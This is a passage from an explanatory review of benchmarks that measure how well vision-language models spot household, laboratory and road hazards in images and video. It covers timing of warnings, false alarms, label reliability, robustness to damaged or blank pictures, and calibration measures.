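| Model | Before the onset | In time | Late, but before the impact | After the impact or never | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 18.4 |
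| Qwen3-VL 4B | 10.7% | 7.3% | 26.5% | 55.5% | 16.3 |

InternVL warned in time in about 97 videos, compared with 61 for GPT-5.1, but it also warned too early in 236, compared with 166. The score treats a premature warning and a missed danger as equally bad, so a model loses nothing by warning too early about a danger it would otherwise have missed. A household that had to restart its robot after every false stop might prefer GPT-5.1, or might find both models too disruptive to use.

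Every video in the set shows an unsafe action, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would interrupt a robot that is acting safely. A program that warns at the same moment in every video, regardless of its content, would also be a useful baseline.

The scoring also understates delay. The models receive two-second clips and name a time within each clip, and the score uses that time. In a real home, the warning couldn't arrive until the clip had ended and the model had finished computing. Pu and colleagues built a faster system in which a small model checks individual frames and passes doubtful ones to a larger model. It scored 24.9, and its delay still averaged 3.1 seconds. In the microwave video, it stopped the robot 1.9 seconds after the point of no return. Pu and colleagues argue that the accident was still preventable because a sealed container takes a while to explode. That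 may be true of the microwave, but a three-second delay would be too long if a robot arm were swinging toward a person.

### Monitoring what a robot sees

Panpatil, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EgoSafetyBench*, included safe scenes among their 1,200 generated five-second videos from the viewpoint of a robot in a home or factory. The main part of the benchmark has 200 videos of each of four kinds:

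- ordinary safe scenes;
- safe scenes that contain something alarming, such as a pet outside the robot's path;
- obvious hazards, such as a robot arm moving into a worker's hand;
- contextual hazards, which depend on details such as what a container holds or where the robot is heading.

Many scenes have versions that differ in only one visible detail. For example, a robot chops vegetables while someone's hand rests beside the cutting board in one version and crosses the blade's path in another.

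Ten models judged each half-second of video from ten frames, without seeing what came before or after. A warning counted as on time if the model's first alarm came no more than half a second after the hazard began. The first two result columns in the table cover individual half-seconds, and the other three cover whole videos.

| Model | Unsafe half-seconds missed | False alarms on safe half-seconds | Hazards caught on time | First alarm too early | Safe videos with an alarm |
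|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4% | 18.5% | 51.5% | 28.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.7% | 17.1% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 50.4% | 6.6% | 40.1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 44.1% | 9.9% | 42.5% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 39.0% | 64.6% |

The best model caught only about half of the hazards on time. Allowing a full second instead of half a second raised the best result to 57.3%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google developed for robots, gave the fewest false alarms of the closed models but missed half of the unsafe moments.

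All ten models missed more of the contextual hazards than of the obvious ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash's miss rates were 27% and 15%, respectively. The models had the most trouble with hazards that depended on how objects were arranged, missing an average of 52% of the half-seconds with such a hazard, compared with 39% for hazards that depended on the robot's own path.

Claude's false alarms were concentrated in 26% of the safe five-second videos. If each half-second had an independent 17% chance of a false alarm, about 85% of the safe videos would contain at least one (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Because the errors tended to recur within the same videos, requiring two alarms in a row before stopping the robot would help less than if they were independent.

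Longer clips didn't reliably help either. When the models also received up to a second of earlier video, the smallest Qwen model missed 67% of unsafe half-seconds instead of 85%, but Qwen3.5 4B missed 57% instead of 44%. Some movement did help, since three of the open-weight models missed 6 to 14 percentage points more when they saw one frame per half-second instead of ten.

The remaining 400 videos test whether written signs can fool the models. They form 200 pairs that show the same scene with a truthful sign in one version and a false sign in the other. In one false version, a kettle steams on a glowing burner with a sticker that reads "COLD — SAFE". False signs led InternVL3.5 4B to label as safe 23% of the hazards it had otherwise caught. Gemini 3.5 Flash made this error for only 2%, but its false alarm rate on safe scenes was 21 percentage points higher when a misleading sign was present.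 It seems to have detected something wrong with the sign and treated that as a physical danger.

False signs also changed Gemma 3 4B's answer on few of the hazards (6%), but only because its answers depended so little on the scene. With truthful signs, it had raised the alarm in more than 99% of the hazardous videos and in most of the safe ones.

### How far to trust the labels

A model can only be as right as the label says it is, and other models produced many of the labels in these tests.

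| Test | Source of the first labels | Human check | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Two auditors reviewed 10% of the data | They found 1.1% and 4.3% of the labels inconsistent |
| *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* | GPT-5, from written scenarios | Two people reviewed every scenario and one image of each | They agreed almost perfectly with each other |
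| Pu and colleagues | Two people per video | Annotators relabeled 238 of the 438 videos | The first two annotators had placed the onset 1.1 seconds apart on average |
| Panpatil and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Two people labeled 200 videos, and a third settled disagreements | Their verdict matched the label for 91.5% of the videos |

Yu and colleagues wanted to keep GPT-4o from reporting hazards that the picture didn't support, such as a danger in every cable. They had it describe the scene without judging it, then propose hazards, and finally reject any that lacked visible evidence. The auditors found few errors, which suggests that this mostly worked, but they could see GPT-4o's answers, and people tend to accept an answer that looks reasonable. Panpatil and colleagues' annotators labeled the videos independently, which is a harder test of the labels.

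Agreement was lowest for contextual hazards. The two annotators agreed on only 71% of the half-seconds in those videos, and where they agreed, the benchmark's label matched theirs 73% of the time. Both annotators therefore supported the label for only about 52% of these half-seconds (0.71 × 0.73). Where the annotators agreed, a model that gave their answer would still be marked wrong more than a quarter of the time. The labels for whole videos are more reliable. They matched the human verdict for 80% of the contextual hazards and 92% of the obvious ones. The benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence of whether a model notices an obvious hazard at all, but much weaker evidence of when it should notice a contextual one.

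Claude Opus 4.7 wrote these labels, and another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, caught the most hazards on time. Models from the same company may classify the same things as dangerous, so Sonnet's narrow lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is weak evidence that it recognizes hazards better. Panpatil and colleagues say that their conclusions would be the same without Sonnet, which is plausible because the other models show the same weaknesses.

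Timing is also a problem for Pu and colleagues. A warning half a second before the labeled onset scores zero, and a warning half a second after it usually scores 100, but the annotators' first estimates of the onset differed by more than a second. Their estimates also differed by 0.80 seconds for the point of no return and 0.62 seconds for the deadline. These differences should be identical if the deadline is always 200 milliseconds before the point of no return, so the annotators may not have followed the definition at first. Relabeling more than half of the videos produced a single answer for each, but it can't make an ambiguous moment precise. Some of the "premature" warnings may have come from models that detected the danger slightly before the annotators did.

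The laboratory labels have a different weakness. The researchers generated 1,970 images and used Gemini 3 Pro to discard those that didn't match their scenarios, which left 1,207. Gemini's decisions agreed with people's on only 63% of a sample of 394 images. (GPT-5.2 Pro did far worse, at 21%, partly because it considered any biohazard waste container a hazard.) People had accepted 125 of the images that Gemini rejected, and these seem to be harder than average. An untrained Gemma 4 model recognized 19% of the hazards in them, compared with 27% in the regular test images. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the models tested, which gave it an advantage over Claude and Qwen because images it had trouble reading were more likely to have been discarded.

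Results from generated images and videos may not apply to real rooms. Panpatil and colleagues ran nine of their models on 20 real clips, and the models' ranking by missed hazards was similar to the one on generated videos, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the same order). This supports using the benchmark to choose between models, but not using its miss rates to predict how many hazards a robot would miss in someone's kitchen, because all the models could do much worse there and still rank in the same order. Larger sets of real footage would help, and *EgoSafe* (2026) is a start, with 250 first-person videos from mobile cameras.

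## How well do models read road scenes?

Real footage is easier to find for roads than for kitchens because many drivers record with dashboard cameras. Some countries also make learner drivers take an official hazard-spotting exam, and researchers can give a model much the same exam.

### GPT-4V in the driver's seat

In their 2023 study of GPT-4V, Wen and colleagues also had the model act as a driver. They gave it frames from road videos one at a time, told it where the car was meant to go, and asked what to do next. During a left turn at a busy intersection, it misread the traffic light in the third frame, inferred that left turns weren't allowed and chose to go straight. During a U-turn at night, it mistook the lights on a side road for its own and stayed where it was.

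GPT-4V was better at working out what other drivers were doing. When it couldn't see a traffic light, it inferred from the brake lights ahead that the traffic was slowing or had stopped. It struggled to tell left from right, judge where a scooter was relative to the car, and give exact positions in the image. Wen and colleagues concluded that such models couldn't yet replace the usual perception methods in automated driving. They picked the examples by hand and calculated no error rates, so the study is a useful list of mistakes GPT-4V could make, but we can't tell from it how often the model made them.

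### Rating risk as a crowd would

In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely GPT-4V's ratings of road risk matched people's. They used 210 photographs taken from a car on German roads, which people in an earlier study had rated for risk from 0 to 10, with about 650 ratings per photograph. The Delft team asked GPT-4V to rate the same photographs and calculated the correlation, *r*, between the model's average for each photograph and the human average. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of averages rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relation.

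| How the risk score was obtained | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V, one photograph per prompt, 211 repeats | 0.38 |
| GPT-4V, four photographs per prompt, one wording, about 19 ratings each | 0.70 |
| GPT-4V, four photographs per prompt, 24 wordings pooled | 0.78 |
| Object detection and the car's speed, without GPT-4V | 0.75 |
| Object detection, speed and the pooled GPT-4V score | 0.83 |

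Averaging helps because a single rating contains noise. Let ρ be the correlation between two separate rounds of ratings by the model, and let *r*₍max₎ be the correlation with people that it would approach after endless repeats. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* rounds has a correlation of

*r*₍n₎ = *r*₍max₎ × √(*n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

With invented values of 0.7 for *r*₍max₎ and 0.4 for ρ, one round gives 0.44 and ten rounds give 0.65. Further rounds add little. Driessen and colleagues' curves have the same general shape, rising quickly and then leveling off.

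But the first row of the table is already an average of 211 ratings, so repetition alone isn't enough. When GPT-4V rated one photograph at a time, it answered "20" out of 100 in 74% of cases, and averaging identical answers adds no information. Showing four photographs together let the model compare them. It often gave the first photograph the lowest score, but the order was random, so this bias averaged out.

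Each question also has its own slant, and pooling answers to different wordings keeps what they have in common. Answers to a question about the risk to pedestrians had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human ratings, while answers about how confident the model would feel as the driver reached −0.76 (negative because more confidence means less risk). The pooled score was only slightly better than the confidence question alone, but nobody knew in advance which question would work best.

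The number of people in view, the size of the detected objects and the car's speed together explained 56% of the variation in human ratings. Adding GPT-4V raised that to 69% (the percentages are the squares of 0.75 and 0.83). The simpler measurements did almost as well without it.

A model's ratings can also correlate highly with human ratings even if the model recognizes hazards poorly. If it rated every photograph 20 points too low, the correlation would stay the same, but it might never give a warning. The human ratings are themselves opinions about ordinary driving and may differ from the actual risk of a crash.

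### Taking the British theory test

Pei, Wu and colleagues, in *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, used the British theory test, which has two parts. Learners must answer at least 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly (86%). They then watch 14 one-minute clips and click when they notice a developing hazard, something that will require the driver to change speed or direction. An early click earns five points, and later clicks earn fewer, down to zero. Car drivers need 44 of 75 points to pass this part.

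For the first part, the team collected 617 practice questions without pictures and 109 with pictures.

| Model | Text questions | Picture questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.60% | 79.82% | 88.21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.35% | 77.06% | 85.21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.01% | 66.97% | 77.49% |

GPT-4o was the only one of these models to pass, but the result depends on how the two sets of questions are combined. The average gives the 109 picture questions as much weight as the 617 text questions. If every question counted equally, GPT-4o would get 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also pass, with 91%. Neither model would pass on the picture questions alone.

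Some of the picture questions may not require the picture either. One shows a cyclist at a roundabout and asks why the cyclist is keeping left while signaling right, so the wording already describes the important part of the scene.

Pei and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the hazard-perception part. They cut 54 official clips into frames 0.2 seconds apart and prompted the models to output 1 for a developing hazard or 0 for none.

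| Model | Hazard frames flagged | Safe frames flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 270 of 272 (99%) | 1,139 of 1,223 (93%) | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 265 of 272 (97%) | 962 of 1,223 (79%) | 22% |

A program that flagged every frame would have a precision of 18%, so GPT-4o's warnings were barely more informative than that program's.

To turn these answers into exam points, Pei and colleagues treated a run of flagged frames as one alarm and measured how well it matched the official hazard:

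overlap = time covered by both / time covered by either

If a six-second alarm covers all of a two-second hazard, the overlap is 2 / 6, or 0.33. The alarm earns points only if the overlap is above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.2, GPT-4o got 100% of the points and GPT-4o-mini got 94%, far above the pass mark of about 59%. With a minimum of 0.5, they got 50% and 48%, and both failed. Pei and colleagues' statement that neither model passed is therefore true only for the stricter settings.

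The exam rewards early reactions, but here the timing made no difference. With the minimum at 0.5, GPT-4o matched 27 hazards and received 135 points, or five per hazard. The other totals also equal five points per matched hazard. A model that raises the alarm almost all the time is unlikely to react late. A closer copy of the human exam would treat the start of each alarm as a click and deduct points for unnecessary clicks.

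The two parts of the exam test different skills. One written question says that parked vehicles obstruct your view at the end of a road and asks what you should do. The question identifies the danger, so the model only needs to know the rule, which is to stop and then move forward slowly. In a clip, the model has to decide which of many objects matters and when it starts to matter. GPT-4o flagged a person in a green jacket on the sidewalk because they might step into the road, and it advised slowing down. The advice follows from a sensible rule, but applying that rule to every pedestrian near a curb would produce warnings along most city streets.

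Pei and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a lack of driving-specific training, to general training that penalizes underestimating risk, and to the prompt. All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Rare events on dashcams

Most driving is routine, so a model can do well on ordinary footage and still fail when something strange happens. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CODA-LM, a benchmark built from photographs of unusual obstacles and other rare road objects. Models had to describe the scene, explain why a marked object mattered and suggest what the driver should do.

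A larger test from November 2026 applies the idea to events in video. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) presents DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories, including collisions, near misses and vehicles out of control. Each model saw 16 frames per clip, and the researchers had checked that the event was identifiable from those frames. They asked about each clip in five ways. One prompt was for a detailed description, and another was about whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening and why.

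DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared each explanation with a reference that people had corrected. It accepted only explanations that described the same event, with the right cause, road users and timing. Its verdicts almost always matched those of human judges on a sample of answers. The table gives results for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Said something was unusual or dangerous | Explained the event correctly | Included it in a plain description |
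|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 39.6% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 72.0% | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| MiniCPM4.5 8B | 87.5% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B | 67.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's 46.5% was the best result for any prompt. The scores in the first column are much less impressive than they look, because every clip contains an unusual event, so DashBench can't measure false alarms. The explanations are better evidence that a model noticed the event, but the strict scoring rejects some answers that would still alert a driver. Some models, for example, described a collision as a near miss. Others invented vehicles or ignored the event.

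The wording of the question mattered here too. GPT-5 found the event in 37% of clips when asked what was dangerous, but in only 20% when asked what was unusual.

The models may do poorly because 16 frames spread over a whole clip include too few of the event. Manalu and colleagues tested this on 823 clips in which the event took up less than half the time, with all 16 frames drawn from the event. GPT-5's average over the five prompts rose from 34.4% to 38.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 33.7% to 38.0%. Too few frames can therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

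Small details may explain some of the rest. *Vision and Language* (2026) reports that in COOOL, another collection of dashcam videos, many hazards cover less than 50 by 50 pixels when the driver starts to react. That is smaller than the knob mark in the full-size kitchen photograph.

Seven models with extra training on driving data did poorly, averaging 10% at best. Their size, 4 to 8 billion parameters, can't fully explain this, because the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 18.5%. The comparison doesn't prove that driving data made them worse, since they started from different models. Proving that would require testing each model before and after the extra training.

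GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were no longer their companies' best models when DashBench appeared. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), GPT-6 Astra steered a real car around a low-speed course of cones in a parking lot, but that setting doesn't test many of DashBench's 88 categories.

### Hazards that are still out of sight

Drivers also have to prepare for things they can't see, such as a child who may step out from behind a stopped bus. The bus is the visible hazard because it hides part of the road. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 523 driving scenarios in which a visible clue comes before the danger, for example when a car ahead brakes for an obstacle only its driver can see. Half the clues appeared at least 1.63 seconds before the danger came into view. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 23 meters in that time.

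Seven small open-weight models received five frames that ended before the danger was visible. Another model scored their answers from 0 to 1. The best of them, Qwen3-VL 8B, scored 0.36 for inferring the hidden danger but only 0.04 for avoiding unsupported claims about risk, so it often warned of things without good evidence from the scene.

Training on similar scenarios raised one model's score for advice from 0.60 to 0.81, but its score for inferring the danger rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The difference was larger for the smallest model, which rose from 0.33 to 0.79 for advice and from 0.26 to 0.27 for inferring the danger. Advice such as "slow down and stay in your lane" is often right whatever is behind a bus, so a model can learn to give it without learning to recognize the clue to the danger. Advice also scores higher when it consists of clear commands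 that a driving system could carry out, which is partly a matter of format.

In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied hidden and slowly developing hazards in Bangladesh, where rickshaws, motorcycles, buses and pedestrians often share roads with few marked lanes. They chose 500 photographs from two existing collections and labeled the main hazard in each, its severity, its timing, and what a careful driver should do. They labeled a risk "immediate" if it was already a threat and "latent" if it might become one later, as when a bus blocks the view. Of the photographs, 404 show latent risks, 41 show immediate ones and 55 show no major hazard.

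The three models were small and open-weight. All of them were right about whether a hazard was present in 88 to 89% of the photographs, but answering "yes" every time would also score 89%. The same comparison is even less flattering for the more detailed questions:

| Question | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B | MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of hazard is it? | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% ("rickshaw") |
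| When is it a threat? | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% ("latent") |

Qwen chose the rickshaw category, which also covers electric three-wheelers, for 426 of the 500 photographs, although such a vehicle was the main hazard in only 205. It seems to have picked a conspicuous vehicle rather than the hazard that mattered most to the driver.

The timing scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options, which suggests a consistent disagreement with the labels. MiniCPM never answered "latent". It chose "immediate" for 217 photographs and "both" for the other 283, although "both" was never the right answer. Part of the disagreement may be over what the words mean, since a single photograph doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Four undergraduates labeled 125 photographs each, and two of them then reviewed the full set, so there is no independent measure of how often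 people would agree.

Underestimating a severe risk is more worrying than calling a latent one immediate, which would at least make a driver careful. InternVL recognized none of the 58 high-severity hazards, Qwen recognized 5%, and MiniCPM recognized 22%. The models mostly gave general advice, often to slow down and get ready to brake, and had trouble choosing more specific actions, such as watching the area behind a bus or not overtaking.

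Training data with too few Bangladeshi roads may partly explain these results, but the study can't establish this because it has no matching photographs from other countries. The same models might do just as badly with a delivery van that hides a crossing in Munich. Qwen's overuse of the rickshaw category also doesn't look like a failure to recognize local vehicles. Al Maruf and colleagues asked the models to flag scenes that might lead them to assume Western features such as marked crossings, and the models flagged almost none of the right ones. But this measures whether a model can predict its own mistakes, not whether it wrongly assumed there was a crossing. A test of geography would need photographs of the same kinds of hazard from several countries, labeled by the same people, and should include larger models.

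## Do models know when they cannot see?

Most of these tests used pictures in which people could make out what mattered. In real use, low sun, fog or a dirty lens can obscure the view, and someone who photographs a smoking pan may have grease on their phone's lens. A driver can avoid an accident in poor visibility by slowing down, and a chatbot can ask for a better photograph, but each has to notice the problem first. If a model answers just as confidently when the lens is muddy, people can't tell from its answer that they should check it.

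### Damaged pictures and black ones

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, which has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions. The images come from only 200 moments in recorded drives, each captured by six cameras, and include 15 damaged copies of every original (200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200). Only 1,261 of the questions are ordinary ones about driving. The other 19,237 mention the damage or ask about it.

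The 15 kinds of damage, or corruptions, include snow, darkness, water on the lens, lost frames, motion blur and heavy compression. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do, and what its steering and speed will be. Two of the models had extra training on driving data, and GPT-4o was the only closed model.

Most models' scores changed little when the team damaged the pictures. The team then replaced the pictures with black ones. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

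| Model | Other road users, clear | Other road users, black | Own steering and speed, clear | Own steering and speed, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
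| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

On the questions about other road users, four of the seven models lost 2.5 points or less without any picture, while the other three lost at least 20. The two columns on the right are weaker evidence. Those questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%. GPT-4o did no better than that with clear pictures, so its score had almost no room to fall without them.

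A large drop in accuracy isn't necessarily a bad sign. With black pictures, Qwen2-VL 72B got 23.5% on the three-option questions, while guessing would get about 33%. It may have declined to answer many of them, as a safe system should, but refusals count as wrong answers in an accuracy score.

GPT-4o's written advice on what the car should do also scored suspiciously well when the pictures were black, with its average grade falling only from 75.8 to 73.2 out of 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer by comparing it with a reference, and advice such as keeping a safe distance suits most scenes. InternVL2 8B's average grade fell much more, from 53.3 to 34.6.

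### Why "going ahead" is such a good guess

DriveBench takes its questions from an older dataset, DriveLM. In DriveLM's questions about the car's own movement, the car is going straight in 78.6% of the correct answers. If a test asked only about direction, a model that always answered "straight" would score 78.6% with clear pictures, in fog, at night and with the cameras switched off. Because its score would never drop, the model would look perfectly robust.

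DriveLM's actual questions also cover speed, so this guess isn't enough to answer them. The effect is much clearer in the questions about other road users, where "going ahead" is nearly always right. Xie and colleagues tested a model that DriveLM's developers had trained on the dataset. It got 95.6% of the road-user questions right with pictures and 90.7% with all visual information removed. On the questions about steering and speed, its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.9%.

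To rebalance the answers, the team chose its 200 moments to include a larger share of turns. It also dropped cases that confuse people, such as a turning car half hidden behind another. "Going ahead" is now right for half of the questions about other road users, and "straight" for roughly 56% of those about the car itself. The team left these as the most common answers because they are also the most common in traffic. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% with and without pictures because it answered "going ahead" every time.

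GPT-4o answered 59.5% of the questions correctly with black pictures, so it must have had some other clue or some luck. The questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates in the image, and a car in the middle of the front view is probably driving ahead in the same lane. To test whether the coordinates helped, the team replaced them with a red box marking the object, which a black picture also hides. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy with black pictures fell from 56.5% to 50.0%, so the coordinates had accounted for about 13 correct answers out of 200.

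A missing picture is much easier to detect from the score when the answer key is balanced. *Seeing without Looking* tested LLaVA on yes-or-no questions, half of which had yes as the correct answer. Its accuracy was 94% with normal pictures, 88% with half of the picture blacked out, 78% with three quarters blacked out and 50% with no picture. With no picture, it answered no to every question and never said that it couldn't tell. If the questions had been about whether a hazard was present, it would have missed every hazard.

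People also answered part of DriveBench, covering 15 of its 200 moments. With clear pictures, they correctly answered 93.3% of the questions about other road users and 69.5% of those about the car's own movement. When the pictures were damaged, their scores fell by about a fifth on both kinds of question, while GPT-4o's fell by less than 3%. Fifteen moments are too few for a precise comparison, but the drop in people's scores is good evidence that the damage hid things they needed to see.

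### Models mention the damage when someone asks

In normal use, the models seldom mentioned that a picture was damaged, so Xie and colleagues tried two ways of drawing attention to the damage. First, they named it in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy fell by an average of 8 points for GPT-4o and 20 for LLaVA-NeXT, partly because the models started replying that they couldn't determine the answer.

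In the second task, the models chose the type of damage from a list. Qwen2-VL 7B was right 77% of the time for weather and lighting, but only 46% across all types. GPT-4o averaged 40%, and the best models averaged 52%. LLaVA-1.5 13B identified blur 80% of the time, although it answered "going ahead" when asked about other road users, whatever the picture showed.

The team concludes that models have some awareness of damage but acknowledge it only when prompted. The second experiment supports this for weather and blur. The first is less convincing, because a model told about a camera crash may be relying on the question's wording. Pairing a clear picture with a question that mentions snow would test that. Both experiments also start from the assumption that something is wrong, so they can't measure how often a model would report damage that isn't there.

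A model that recognizes damage to a picture can be useful even if it never judges the scene. The team had InternVL2 identify the damage and choose a matching program to restore the picture, then passed the result to BEVFormer, a network that locates objects in three dimensions. In snow, restoration raised BEVFormer's detection score from 16.9 to 41.3, compared with 51.7 on clear pictures. When the damage had reduced the number of colors, restoration lowered the score from 36.4 to 29.7.

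### Three measures of confidence

A model that can't see well will make more mistakes. For safety, its confidence should fall too, so that a person or another system can tell which answers to check. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and researchers usually report it with two or three measures.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about kitchen photographs. It gives a confidence of 90% for five answers, four of which are right, and 60% for the other five, two of which are right.

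Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = (5/10) × |90% − 80%| + (5/10) × |60% − 40%| = 15%

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

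Lower is better for both. A model that always gave a confidence of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and a lower one in 2:

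AUROC = (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 71%

Here 100% means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 50% means that it doesn't separate them at all.

A model can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. If it gave every answer a confidence of 60% and got 60% of them right, its ECE would be zero. But its AUROC would be 50%, and its confidence would not help in deciding which photographs to retake.

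### Glare, fog, blur and a dirty lens

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) used all three measures. The team, from two universities and Mercedes-Benz, tested five models with up to 10 billion parameters on four sets of driving questions. They altered the pictures by adding glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches resembling dirt on a lens.

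Two of the question sets give very different results. DrivingVQA comes from French driving theory tests and tests both understanding of the picture and knowledge of the rules. The questions in NuScenes-QA-mini are about objects, such as whether they are present, how many there are and what they are doing. The table compares results on clear pictures and pictures with glare, in percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, theory test | Accuracy, objects | ECE, objects | AUROC, objects |
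|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 → 56.4 | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 55.2 → 54.7 | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 53.8 → 52.8 | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA 4B | 50.4 → 50.9 | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 10B | 45.5 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

On the theory test, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On the object questions, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 12.6 points and raised its calibration error by 13.9. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 92% on clear pictures (42.1 + 49.5) and 93% with glare (29.5 + 63.4). On that assumption, the model got more answers wrong with glare but was no less confident.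 The same calculation for Gemma gives 93% in both conditions.

Glare was much worse for Qwen than the other corruptions, none of which lowered its score on the object questions by more than 1.5 points. The average loss over all four is about 4 points, which hides how badly the model fails under glare.

Nvidia designed Alpamayo 1.5 for driving, and it can also answer questions. It was the most accurate of the five on objects and the least accurate on the theory test. Its calibration error on objects was the lowest, but its AUROC on clear pictures was close to 50%, so its uncertainty was almost no help in picking out the wrong answers. (The AUROC figures use an uncertainty score that also considers how much the answer depends on the important parts of the picture, so they don't necessarily describe the same confidence as the ECE.)

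The other two sets are less informative. One requires estimates of distances and directions, and no model got more than 20% right even on clear pictures. The other has only 50 questions, so the rise in Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 50% with glare is a difference of four answers.

Mammen and colleagues then tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, a method that needs no further training and uses a model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the input) to emphasize the relevant parts of the picture. Alpamayo gained 7 to 8 points on the theory test under every condition and 3 to 9 on objects, but lost 1 to 4 points on distances and directions. LLaVA-OneVision got worse on objects under every condition. Qwen recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points it had lost to glare.

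Better accuracy didn't always bring better calibration. On the theory test, Alpamayo's accuracy rose, but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse. The method also adds to response time, usually by less than a second but by up to three seconds for one model.

### Robust or only guessing

A model whose accuracy stays the same in fog may be good at seeing through fog, or it may not have used the picture much in the first place. The theory-test results fit either explanation. A mirage score would help decide between them, but the study didn't test the models without pictures.

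Accuracy under a single kind of damage can't settle the question. The two explanations lead to different predictions once the test also changes the right answer or removes the information altogether:

| Picture | A model that sees through the damage | A model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog, and people can still see the pedestrian | Reports the pedestrian | Gives its usual answer |
| The same fog without the pedestrian | Reports a clear road | Gives its usual answer |
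| Fog too thick for people to see anything | Says it can't tell | Gives its usual answer |

The third row is the easiest to test, because a tester can keep increasing the damage. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models on pictures from twelve benchmarks, blurring the pictures in seven steps. Many answers stayed the same through all seven steps, even when the outlines of objects were impossible to make out. An answer counted as unchanged only if it was the same at every step, since a model whose answers change can return to its first one by luck.

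When blurring an image doesn't change a model's answer, the answer didn't depend on the detail that the blur removed. The model may still have used the picture, because blur leaves large patches of color, which may be enough to tell a beach from a forest. But recognizing a hazard could depend on a detail that blur removes, such as the gap between a towel and a flame.

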